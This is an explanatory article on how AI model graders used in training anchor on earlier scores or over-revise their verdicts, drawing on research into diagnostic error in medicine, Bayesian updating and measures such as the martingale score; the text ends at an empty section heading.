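# Anchoring and overcorrection in AI graders that score revised work: what research on medical diagnosis shows

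## Repeated grading in training and repeated diagnosis in medicine

A model grader is an AI model that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers use one when no program can check an answer automatically, as with an essay or medical advice, and paying people to read every output would cost too much. Research papers often call it an LLM (large language model) judge. The model it scores is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries responses, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that earned more. During training, the grader supplies that reward. If its scores err in a consistent direction, the policy learns the error too.

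During training, a grader often scores the same piece of work more than once. The policy submits a draft, receives a score and comments, and submits a revision, and the grader's second prompt may include the first score. Physicians work in a similar way. They form an opinion of a patient within minutes, act on it, and then have to decide how to interpret a blood test that arrives an hour later. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how such judgements go wrong and testing remedies, so their results are worth comparing with the much newer research on graders. One important limit of the parallel is that a patient's disease usually stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, whereas the grader's first score was for a different version of the work.

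### From a score to a training signal

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a service that the company is now retiring, describes how a developer prompts a separate model to grade the outputs of the model in training. The developer writes a prompt with blanks, which software fills for each output using only the row of training data (the question and perhaps a reference answer) and the new output itself. The grader replies with a number, and any other reply counts as zero.

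For open-ended work the grader usually applies a rubric, the written criteria and scale for scoring. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the usual arithmetic. The rubric for a query x lists criteria, each with a weight wₖ. For each criterion the grader receives the query, the policy's response o and that one criterion, and returns a verdict zₖ, which is True or False. The reward is

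r(x, o) = Σ wₖ · [zₖ = True] / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where the square bracket equals 1 for a True verdict and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only positive weights, so a rubric can also contain penalties.

An essay rubric might give 5 points for a clear thesis, 5 for structure, 6 for readable prose, 6 for evidence behind every claim and 3 for an answer to the strongest objection. A first draft that meets only the first three criteria earns 16 of 25 points, or 0.64, which is 3.2 on a five-point scale.

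The effect of a 0.64 score on the policy depends on the other scores around it. Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy writes several responses to the same query, and training makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the group averages 0.60, training makes the essay more likely. Had the grader marked it 2.8 instead of 3.2, training would have made the same essay less likely. Training does not favour one response over another when their scores tie, and ties are common. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight responses, six scoring 0.8, one 0.6 and one zero, where 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie. When they had the grader rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of True or False, ties became rarer and the trained policies scored higher on average in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the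 ratings were not consistently more accurate. Small differences between scores evidently affect training whether or not they are correct.

Developers can also use scores to train a model on preferences between responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems that turn criterion scores into a label for which of two responses is better. The developer then trains on the pair directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Revision naturally produces such pairs. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), one language model refines an answer and then judges whether the new version is better than the old. If it is, the next round starts from the new version, and the loop stops at the first loss or after ten rounds. This leaves a chain of answers in which the judge preferred each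 to the one before. Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on the last answer of each chain, so the verdicts served more to filter answers than to supply training pairs.

The third use is an accept-or-revise gate. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of the company's agent platform, describes a grader that checks finished work against a rubric and either passes it or explains which criteria failed. The agent then revises the work, and the loop repeats up to a limit, which is three iterations by default. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe a run in which an agent wrote a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The first draft met five of seven requirements. The second met six, but the grader rejected it because the agent had cited a press release filed with the US securities regulator for a company's annual loss, and the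 rubric required the annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed. This loop improves a document without training a model, but it becomes part of training once a developer keeps the accepted drafts as examples for the next policy.

### Successive drafts and successive policies

Grading repeats in two ways that are easy to confuse. Within an episode, meaning a single attempt at a task from first prompt to final submission, the policy may submit several drafts. Each cycle of grading, revising and resubmitting is a revision round. Grading also repeats over training, while the policy itself changes. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes gradual changes made by sampling many answers and favouring the best, so the model that answers a question in the fifth pass through the data differs slightly from the one that answered it in the first.

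*ProCrit* (2026) trains a policy model to detect sarcasm in posts that combine image and text. In the first stage, the policy writes drafts and is rewarded partly on a critic model's score. In the second stage, it rewrites a selection of those drafts, both correct and incorrect, using the critic's feedback. The reward formula for this stage deliberately takes the earlier attempt into account by adding a reward for improvement over the draft.

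*Autorubric* (2026) reports a typical pattern of scores across successive policies. A small language model trained for five passes on prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. Its mean rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. These scores compare versions of the model, which did not revise its responses. Rubrics can also change during training. Shan and Shao describe rubrics that change as the policy improves, and they warn that changing both together can cause feedback loops and drifting criteria.

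Experiments on anchoring and over-revision involve successive drafts, or one unchanged text that a grader judges twice, because only these cases include an earlier verdict on the same work. Premature closure and overcorrection can occur at a first reading. The effect of any of these errors on learning has to be studied across successive policies.

### What reaches the grader from earlier rounds

Ordinarily, a grader in training sees nothing from earlier gradings. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a standard GRPO set-up in which a fixed grader receives the user's prompt, the policy's response and a reference answer, and returns a score from 1 to 10. This is fresh grading, in which the grader scores the current draft with no record of earlier drafts, scores or comments. A revision loop can also use fresh grading. Nowicki and Bhat's grader starts each round with a new context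 window (the text a model has available when it responds) containing only the rubric and the work. In the three-round loop in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), the writing model receives a mark and a comment on every rubric item, but the grader's prompt contains only the assignment, the rubric, the files and a record of whether the code ran.

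A grader sees a text's revision history because the software around it supplies that history, often for reasons that have little to do with grading. The simplest form is a label saying that the text is a revision. An attempt number gives slightly more information, and any loop that limits the number of attempts has to track it anyway. Anthropic's platform, for instance, numbers every evaluation from zero in the event log that developers read. Its documentation does not describe passing that number to the grader, but developers who build their own pipeline could pass it by adding one line to the prompt template.

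A prior score, the score given to an earlier draft, is passed on in the same way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists three routes: a metadata tag on the revision, a label inherited from an earlier stage of the pipeline, and the result of the grader's own previous round. To measure how far such a tag shifts the next score, the experiment adds just two lines to the prompt. At a gate, accepted work does not come back, so every prior score in the grader's prompt is a failing one.

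Earlier comments tend to reach a grader through the conversation history. Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen, its software library for building multi-agent systems, describes a design in which a coder and a reviewer exchange messages until the reviewer approves or the rounds run out. If the reviewer's context keeps the exchange, it includes the reviewer's own past objections when the next version arrives. Comments can also reach a grader through the writer. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how AI research agents revise long reports, one model scores a draft on every criterion and justifies each score, and a second model turns some of the failures into feedback for the next draft. If a policy opens its revision with a note on what it fixed, the next grader receives some of that feedback.

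The most history a grader can be given is the whole conversation. The scoring prompt in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives the current round number, the total number of rounds, all the user's messages and the assistant's previous responses. Comparison methods such as Refine-n-Judge have to show the judge the earlier draft because it chooses between that draft and the revision.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale within a single grading, since many graders write a critique before giving the verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the verdict first gave the best-trained policies in 12 of 16 settings, most clearly with the weaker grader. They suggest that a mistaken critique may anchor the verdict that follows, which is a reasonable guess about the cause.

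### The clinical counterpart

A physician's working diagnosis is the current best explanation of a patient's illness. It guides treatment while a list of alternatives, the differential diagnosis, stays open. Information then arrives over hours or days from the patient's own account, the examination, laboratory results, scans, a specialist's opinion and the response to a first treatment. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) summarises one standard model of diagnostic reasoning, in which clinicians generate hypotheses early and then test them in repeated cycles. The paper lists early cues that can unduly influence what follows, including a triage label (the category a patient receives on arrival), a preliminary test result and another clinician's first impression. Electronic health records display many of these cues prominently.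 The cues closely resemble a metadata tag on a resubmitted draft.

Vignette studies are one of the three main ways researchers study diagnosis. They give clinicians written cases and vary one detail while holding the rest constant, so they can show whether that detail changes the diagnosis. They cannot show how large the effect is on a ward, where fatigue and interruptions may worsen it and a colleague's question may stop it. Clinicians may receive the case all at once, in stages, or as they request tests. The staged format is closest to repeated grading.

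A cohort study follows real patients, for example everyone admitted through one emergency department in a year, and compares their first diagnoses with their final ones. It can show how often early labels turn out wrong and what happens to those patients. It can't easily show that the label caused the mistake, because difficult cases are more likely to get both wrong labels and late diagnoses. Reviewing the records afterwards to find the cause doesn't help much either. Martínez and Martínez cite a study in which even experts on diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a case contained.

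In a simulator trial, researchers randomly assign clinicians to different versions of a scenario or different kinds of training, then record what they do as a case unfolds with a mannequin or an actor. This shows how clinicians examine patients, order tests and work together under time pressure. But the trials are usually small, and participants know that no patient is at risk.

By this classification, the prior-score experiment of Kapetanovic and colleagues is a vignette study with models in place of physicians. It has an advantage over clinical vignette studies because researchers can give the same grader the same case a hundred times, with no memory carried over between trials. It also includes a baseline, which clinical vignettes sometimes lack. Martínez and Martínez criticise an experiment in which a patient's suggested diagnosis swayed physicians, because nobody had recorded what the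 physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion. Without that record, one cannot tell whether the suggestion changed an existing opinion or created a new one.

### An essay, a patient and three errors

The essay that scored 3.2 is resubmitted with a source for every claim. Under the rubric, it now earns 22 of 25 points, or 4.4 out of 5, which is above the pass mark of 4.0. But the grader's prompt now includes the prior score of 3.2. In a comparable medical case, a breathless patient arrives at a hospital and the triage nurse enters "heart failure" in the record. The chest X-ray then shows no fluid in the lungs, a blood marker that heart failure usually raises is low, and one calf is swollen. These findings fit a clot in the lung better than heart failure.

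Anchoring occurs when an earlier value or verdict influences the present judgement more than it should, given its value as evidence, as when the grader gives the revised essay 3.7 or the physician interprets the clear X-ray as early heart failure. Premature closure is settling on a verdict before gathering or examining enough evidence, as when the grader sees that the essay now has footnotes and passes it without checking any, or the physician starts treating the heart without ordering a scan. Over-revision is changing a judgement more than the new information warrants. At worst, a correct verdict is dropped, as when a physician who has found the clot abandons the diagnosis over one stray normal reading, or a grader that has rightly passed the essay fails it after an unsupported complaint.

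Graders show a related fault called overcorrection, in which they become stricter and so mark down correct work. This can happen without an earlier verdict.

The old 3.2 still has some value to the grader, even though it describes the previous draft. The thesis, structure and prose earned their 16 points the first time and may not have changed in the revision. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* counts a revision as successful only if it addresses the feedback and leaves unrelated content alone. An earlier grade can therefore be good evidence about most of a new draft but no evidence about the paragraph that changed, which usually determines whether the draft should now pass.

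## How far a judgement should move when new information arrives

Calling a judgement anchored or over-revised assumes there is a correct amount for it to move. If the work stays the same and only the evidence about it changes, probability theory gives that amount fairly exactly. For a revised draft, the correct amount also depends on how much the revision changed the work and how reliable both scores are.

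### Contrary advice about unchanged work

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% becomes 4 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

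Suppose a grader has failed an essay and is 80% confident in that verdict. Another model, which is right about such essays 70% of the time, would pass it. If the verdict is right, the other model disagrees only when it makes a mistake, which is 30% of the time. If the verdict is wrong, it disagrees 70% of the time. The new odds are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 12/7, or about 1.7 to 1.

The same calculation can be done with probabilities. When the grader and adviser disagree, either the verdict is right and the adviser wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or the verdict is wrong and the adviser right, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that the verdict is right, given the disagreement, is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The grader's confidence should fall from 80% to about 63%, but the verdict should stand. If the adviser is equally reliable on good and bad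 essays, a single contrary opinion should overturn a pass-or-fail verdict only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the grader's confidence.

If a second adviser with the same accuracy also disagrees, the odds fall to 0.73 to 1, or 42%, and the verdict should change. That holds only if the two advisers make their mistakes independently. If the second is a copy of the first running on the same prompt, its opinion adds very little and confidence should stay near 63%. A critic that repeats its objection also adds very little. A bare "Are you sure?" carries no information unless people ask it more often when the verdict is wrong.

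Because the rule works by multiplication, the order of the evidence makes no difference to the result. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this path independence. Researchers can use it as a simple check on a grader without knowing the right answer. A grader that reads a favourable critique and then a hostile one should reach the same judgement as if it had read them in the reverse order. The paper also uses the standard terms conservatism (or under-reaction) for moving less than the rule requires and over-reaction for moving more.

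Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A fair test of AI graders therefore has to vary the strength of the evidence. If graders behave as people do, a researcher who tests them only with weak objections will conclude that they change their scores too much, and one who tests them only with decisive evidence will conclude that they change them too little.

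### A new score for a revised draft

Now suppose the essay comes back revised and the grader can see its old score. The old draft has true quality q₁ and the new draft q₂, both on a 100-point scale. The revision changes quality by an expected amount d plus an unpredictable part with variance t². The old score equals q₁ plus an error, and a fresh reading of the new draft gives q₂ plus an error. Both errors have variance s², and their correlation is r. The grader has a diffuse prior, meaning it knows nothing else about how good such essays tend to be.

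Adding d to the old score turns it into an estimate of q₂. The error in this estimate comes from the old scoring error and from the unpredictable part of the revision, so its variance is s² + t². The fresh reading has error variance s², and the covariance between the two errors is rs². If the grader puts weight w on the adjusted old score and 1 − w on the fresh reading, the variance of the combined error is

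w²(s² + t²) + (1 − w)²s² + 2w(1 − w)rs².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = s²(1 − r) / (t² + 2s²(1 − r)).

If the typical scoring error is 4 points (s = 4) and errors are independent (r = 0), the old score's weight is 16/36, or 0.44, after a light edit whose effect is predictable to within about 2 points (t = 2). After a rewrite that might move quality by 10 points either way (t = 10), the weight is 16/132, or 0.12. The old score helps most when the draft has hardly changed. Weighting it this way reduces the typical error from 4 points to 3.0 after the light edit, but only to 3.75 after the rewrite.

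Applying the formula to each criterion separately can also make sense. For the resubmitted essay's unchanged thesis, t is zero and the best estimate is the simple average of two independent readings. For its new evidence, t is large and the old mark should count for almost nothing.

If the two readings are equally noisy, the weight on the old score can't exceed one half for any values of s, t and r, so some cases of anchoring are easy to identify. The grader that gave the resubmitted essay 3.7 could see the old 3.2. If it would have given 4.4 on a fresh reading, the old score lowered the new one by 0.7 of the 1.2 points between 3.2 and 4.4, a weight of 0.58, which is too high. Allowing for expected improvement makes the weight even higher, because the adjusted old score is closer to 4.4.

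The old score should get zero weight in two cases. The first is when r = 1, because the old score then contains exactly the same error as the fresh reading and adds only uncertainty about what the revision did. This is a realistic worry when one model applies one rubric to both drafts, since it probably misreads both in similar ways. At r = 0.9, the weight for the light edit falls from 0.44 to 0.22. The second case is when the old score has nothing to do with the quality of the work. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew each prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so every shift they measured moved the score away from the best estimate.

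Kapetanovic and colleagues' prompt presented the random number as a genuine earlier score. Giving some weight to an earlier score can be rational when a grader has no reason to doubt it, so the experiment is better evidence that graders fail to score independently than that they reason badly. The researchers claim only a lack of independence, and they cite work on human raters in which seeing earlier scores improved calibration when individual ratings were noisy.

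Even so, a blended score can be a poor training signal. Suppose two attempts at the same assignment have final drafts that would both get 80 on a fresh reading, but their first drafts scored 60 and 76. With a weight of 0.12 on the first score, and leaving out the expected improvement because it is the same for both, the blended scores are 77.6 and 79.5. Each may be a sensible estimate of quality, but GRPO would favour the second attempt because of its first draft. Keeping the scores independent also lets a developer combine them later at any weight. A developer who has only a blended score and doesn't know the weight can't recover the fresh reading, and averaging the blended score with the old one would count the first reading twice.

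### When reconsidering is worthwhile

Instead of supplying a prior score, a developer might ask the grader to reconsider its verdict on unchanged work. Whether this helps depends on how often the grader was right to begin with. Let p be its initial accuracy, c the correction rate (the share of wrong verdicts that become right) and b the backfire rate (the share of right verdicts that become wrong). Reconsidering every verdict changes accuracy by

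(1 − p)c − pb,

which is positive only if b/c is below (1 − p)/p. The table shows how quickly that limit tightens, and what happens to a grader that corrects 40% of its errors and abandons 10% of its right verdicts.

| Initial accuracy | Reconsidering helps only if b/c is below | Change in accuracy when c = 40% and b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | +15 points |
| 76% | 0.32 | +2 points |
| 90% | 0.11 | −5 points |

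Reconsidering improves the accuracy of a grader that is right 90% of the time only if it corrects wrong verdicts at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones, and even perfect reconsideration could add only 10 percentage points. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives an equivalent rule and points out that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for abandoning more than 1 in 19 right verdicts. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already divided accuracy after self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

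Two results in Tianzhu Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) show how initial accuracy affects whether revision helps. Llama-3.1-8B began with only 17.4% of its answers right on a set of school mathematics problems. When told to revise, it corrected 35.0% of its errors and abandoned 19.1% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began at 89% on yes-or-no reading questions. It also corrected 35.0% of its errors and abandoned only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. The tasks differ, so these results don't compare the two models, but they show that revision can lower accuracy even when a model abandons few of its right answers.

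A more accurate model's remaining errors may also be harder for it to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Reconsidering therefore raises the most accurate model's score only if it changes fewer than about 1.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Three models are thin evidence for a trend, but the results of *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, fit it. Self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and the loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones.

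Higher initial accuracy makes the limit on b/c stricter, but an accurate model can still gain from reconsidering. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On school science questions, OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, corrected 36.8% of its errors and abandoned 12.8% of its right answers. Its b/c of 0.35 was above the limit of 0.31, and its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points, though the margin of error included a small gain. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% and still gained 3.9 points, because it corrected half of its errors and abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also reports gains on every benchmark when it pools results across models, but smaller gains on two hard benchmarks for a model whose first answers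 were already strong.

In these experiments, models reconsidered their own answers to questions, which is not quite grading. The arithmetic also applies to graders, but the rates may not. Kapetanovic and colleagues report a case closer to grading, in which GPT-4.1 rechecked marketing messages that a smaller model had sorted into three compliance categories. The smaller model had been right 49.66% of the time. Without seeing the earlier label, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the errors and kept 76.26% of the correct labels. It therefore corrected 48 labels and made 52 correct ones wrong, a net loss of four out of 441, even though about half the original labels had been wrong.

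The rates depend on the whole set-up, and small details can change them. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model corrected 12.3% of its errors on a general knowledge test. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, while its backfire rate rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%, and the net effect of the challenge went from roughly neutral to a gain of 5.7 points. Reitich found that rates measured on one mix of easy and hard problems can lead to wrong predictions for another. The mix of work a grader sees changes during training as the policy improves, so a developer would have to measure these rates more than once.

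The rule also assumes that a backfire does as much harm as a correction does good. If failing good work does twice as much damage as passing bad work, or the other way round, the developer has to count verdicts in each direction separately. A developer could also send back only the verdicts in which the grader has least confidence, where p is lower and the limit looser. Tianzhu Zhang trained classifiers to choose which answers to revise. For one model on the reading questions, revising everything reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For another model, on causal inference, the classifier blocked every useful change, eliminating a gain of almost 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

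### Measuring a single change of mind

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change on a second pass. It is easy to measure because it requires only two verdicts on the same work and no knowledge of the right answer, but a high flip rate may be good or bad. In Lee's long-reply test, Qwen3-4B flipped at least 24% of its answers. For every 1,000 questions, it corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right answers to wrong ones. Graders that use random sampling also flip some verdicts without new information, so researchers need a control run to measure how many. The flip rate is even less informative between successive drafts, because a fail on the first and a pass on the second may both be correct.

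Correction and backfire rates also show the direction of changes, but calculating them requires the right verdict for every item and a record of each item before and after. They can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone. In a published result that Reitich discusses, GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction, which could reflect anything from 8 backfires and no corrections to 17 backfires and 9 corrections. Correction rates are also hard to estimate for accurate graders, because they make few errors. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports backfires as a share of all answers rather than of initially correct answers, so its figures must be divided by initial accuracy before they are used as b in the rule above.

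Neither rate shows whether a change of confidence was the right size. Researchers measure this by dividing the observed change by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. In the 80% and 70% example, the rule prescribes a fall of 16.8 points, so a grader that fell to 50% would have a ratio of 1.8. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ratio of 2.58 for contrary advice. That ratio would take the grader to about 37% and reverse its verdict. Calculating the ratio requires the grader's confidence before and after, and a known reliability for the new information. The ratio is undefined when the information is worthless, because the prescribed change is then zero.

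Written comments rarely come with a stated reliability. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoid this problem by taking the likelihoods from the model itself. They measure the probability the model assigns to a piece of evidence under each of two claims, calculate the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that this implies, and compare it with the change that occurs when the model is given the evidence. The slope of observed against expected changes should be 1. It was below 1 in every model tested, and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models for which they tabulate it, though larger models generally did better. They don't know why the slopes are low, but suspect that the improbable wording of their evidence contributes. They tested only base models, which have had no training as assistants, and the test checks only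 whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model with badly wrong likelihoods could pass.

Another option is to use human judgements as the standard. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares how models change their forecasts with how a human crowd following the same events changes its own. An AI grader could be compared in the same way with a panel of expert markers who scored both drafts, though the panel would cost some money and any bias its members shared would become part of the standard.

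An overall ratio can also hide two errors that partly cancel. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) studied people judging from a series of clues. It used a regression on log-odds to estimate separately how much of a person's earlier belief persisted and how strongly they reacted to each new clue. Participants' earlier beliefs faded towards 50%, and they also over-reacted to informative clues. Separating the two effects requires many updates from each judge.

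Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) may give the most relevant version of this idea for graders in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They separate what a belief predicts from its weight, meaning the number of new observations it is worth. One head in two coin tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should move the first estimate much more. To measure weight, they gave nine language models evidence about a coin, added further tosses, and used a regression to find how much the old and new evidence each contributed to the final estimate. An ideal observer gives 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones. These models gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 new tosses when the prompt listed every toss, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. Larger models did no better. When the models first wrote out the counts, this weight was between 58 and 67 in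 both formats.

A prior score is this kind of summary, a number without the reading that produced it. If the coin results carry over, a grader may give it far too much or too little weight, and there may be no single answer to whether graders overweight prior scores in general. Essays lack the exact solution that coin tosses have, but a researcher could run the same regression on grades, with the old score and a fresh reading as the two inputs, and compare the result with the formula for w.

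### Testing a sequence of beliefs

Some tests can be run without knowing the right answer or how reliable the evidence is. They rely on the fact that a rational belief has no predictable drift. If a grader expects that reading on will, on average, leave it less confident, it has reason to be less confident now. In the 80% and 70% example, the adviser will disagree with probability 0.38, taking confidence to 63.2%, and agree with probability 0.62, taking it to 90.3%. The probability-weighted average is exactly 80%. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

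He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measure for language models. The score is the slope from a regression of the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. A slope of zero is consistent with rational updating. A positive slope means that high initial beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall, which they call belief entrenchment. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting, disputed opinions and the review of academic papers. For paper review, the model decided whether a conference should accept a paper after reading the abstract, the reviewers' reports and the replies. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning and averaged 0.086 for paper review. At that slope, beliefs about two papers that start at 80% and 30% move a further 4 points apart with each step of reasoning.

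Computing the score requires initial and final beliefs on many items, which a second model had to infer from the written reasoning. Its ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators on a small sample. In forecasting, where the outcomes were later known, set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. He and colleagues could not show this for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. Random error in the initial beliefs lowers the slope, so the true entrenchment may be greater than they report. The measure also fails to detect a grader that never revises its beliefs, because its slope is exactly zero.

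Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a different test from the same property. They define the movement of a belief π as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50%. For a rational judge, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a rational judge who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. For a single change from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). A rational belief has no expected change, so this difference averages zero.

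The running example confirms this. Expected movement is 0.38 × 0.168² + 0.62 × 0.103², or about 0.017. Uncertainty starts at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and falls to 0.143 on average, also a reduction of about 0.017.

Beliefs move more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies when people over-react to evidence or forget what they knew before, and less when people under-react or lean too heavily on their earlier belief. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Careless reporting could explain the excess only if there were an implausible amount of it, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. The same excess in a grader would suggest over-revision, and too little movement would suggest anchoring.

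The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 170 updates of the size in the example. Noise in the stated beliefs adds movement, so a grader that gives a slightly different probability each time it reads the same text will appear to over-react. The test also cannot detect errors in updates that start from exactly 50%.

Both tests apply only to beliefs about a fixed question, such as whether this draft meets the criterion for evidence or whether the final version will pass. They don't apply to scores for successive drafts, which should rise if the revisions improve the work. Both tests can also miss premature closure, because a judge who ignores a piece of evidence has the same sequence of beliefs as one who never received it, and that sequence can be rational. Finding out whether a grader stopped too soon requires a record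 of what it examined.

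## Anchoring: when an earlier verdict pulls the next one

In a demonstration published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, people who saw 10 answered 25% and those who saw 65 answered 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so the two groups should have given the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman called the effect anchoring. The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

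Psychologists often measure the effect with an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two groups' typical answers by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel, that is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people. If each answer is a weighted average of the anchor and the person's own estimate, the index equals the anchor's weight. Researchers can then compare it with the weight the anchor deserves, which is zero for a spun wheel and w for an earlier score.

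### Framing, confirmation bias and useful priors

Framing is a change in judgement caused by wording the same facts differently. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people strongly preferred a policy described as saving 200 of 600 lives to the same policy described as letting 400 die. A grader would show framing if it scored the same essay differently after reading "meets three of five criteria" than after reading "fails two of five criteria". The label "this is a revision" is a borderline case, because it adds a fact about the essay as well as a way of describing it.

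Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for a favoured hypothesis, read unclear evidence as support, and discount the rest. Martínez and Martínez say anchoring occurs when a person first weighs a piece of information, and confirmation bias occurs in the search and interpretation that follow. An anchored physician could order every relevant test and still overestimate the chance of heart failure, whereas a physician with confirmation bias orders the blood test for heart failure and skips the scan that might show a clot. Graders have less room for confirmation bias when the whole work is a short text in the prompt than when they choose which files to open or which sources to check.

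An earlier value can also be useful. Martínez and Martínez note that giving clinicians the base rate of a disease as an explicit starting point can improve their estimates, because people otherwise tend to ignore base rates. Similarly, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes putting an already scored example from the same category into the prompt to keep the grader's scale steadier from one item to the next. Movement towards an earlier value therefore shows anchoring only if the value was uninformative, like the one from the wheel, or if the researcher knows how informative it was.

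### Separating anchoring from confirmation

Most clinical vignettes use anchors that carry diagnostic information. In the experiment that Martínez and Martínez criticise, the cue was a patient's suggested diagnosis. Such a suggestion might work as an anchor, but it also gives the physician a hypothesis to confirm. Both anchoring and confirmation bias would lead to the same wrong diagnosis, yet their remedies differ. A pause or a second reference point may be enough to counter a simple anchor, while confirmation bias probably requires searching for contrary evidence.

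Their proposed design independently varies the kind of cue physicians receive and whether they state their own hypotheses before or after receiving it. The cue is either neutral, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or relevant, such as a suggested diagnosis. A control group receives no cue. The table adapts the design to a grader about to score a revised essay.

| | Grader gives a provisional score, then sees the cue and scores again | Grader sees the cue, then scores |
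|---|---|---|
| Neutral number | "The file size is 3.2 megabytes" appears after the provisional score | The same line appears above the essay |
| Earlier verdict | "An earlier draft scored 3.2" appears after the provisional score | The same line appears above the essay |

If the file size moves the score away from the control, the grader is anchoring on a bare number. If the earlier verdict moves the score further than the file size does, the extra movement comes from the verdict's meaning, which includes its legitimate value as evidence as well as any confirmation bias. Comparing the two columns shows whether committing to a score first protects the grader from these effects. The provisional score could itself become an anchor, so the left-hand column needs its own control, in which the grader scores twice and sees no cue in between.

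Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording how people reach a diagnosis, especially which tests they order. If they mostly order tests that could support the suggested disease, that is direct evidence of confirmation bias. The equivalent for a grader with tools is a log of the files it opened and the searches it ran. Logs are easy to collect and would be more informative than the final score alone.

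### The triage label in 108,000 emergency visits

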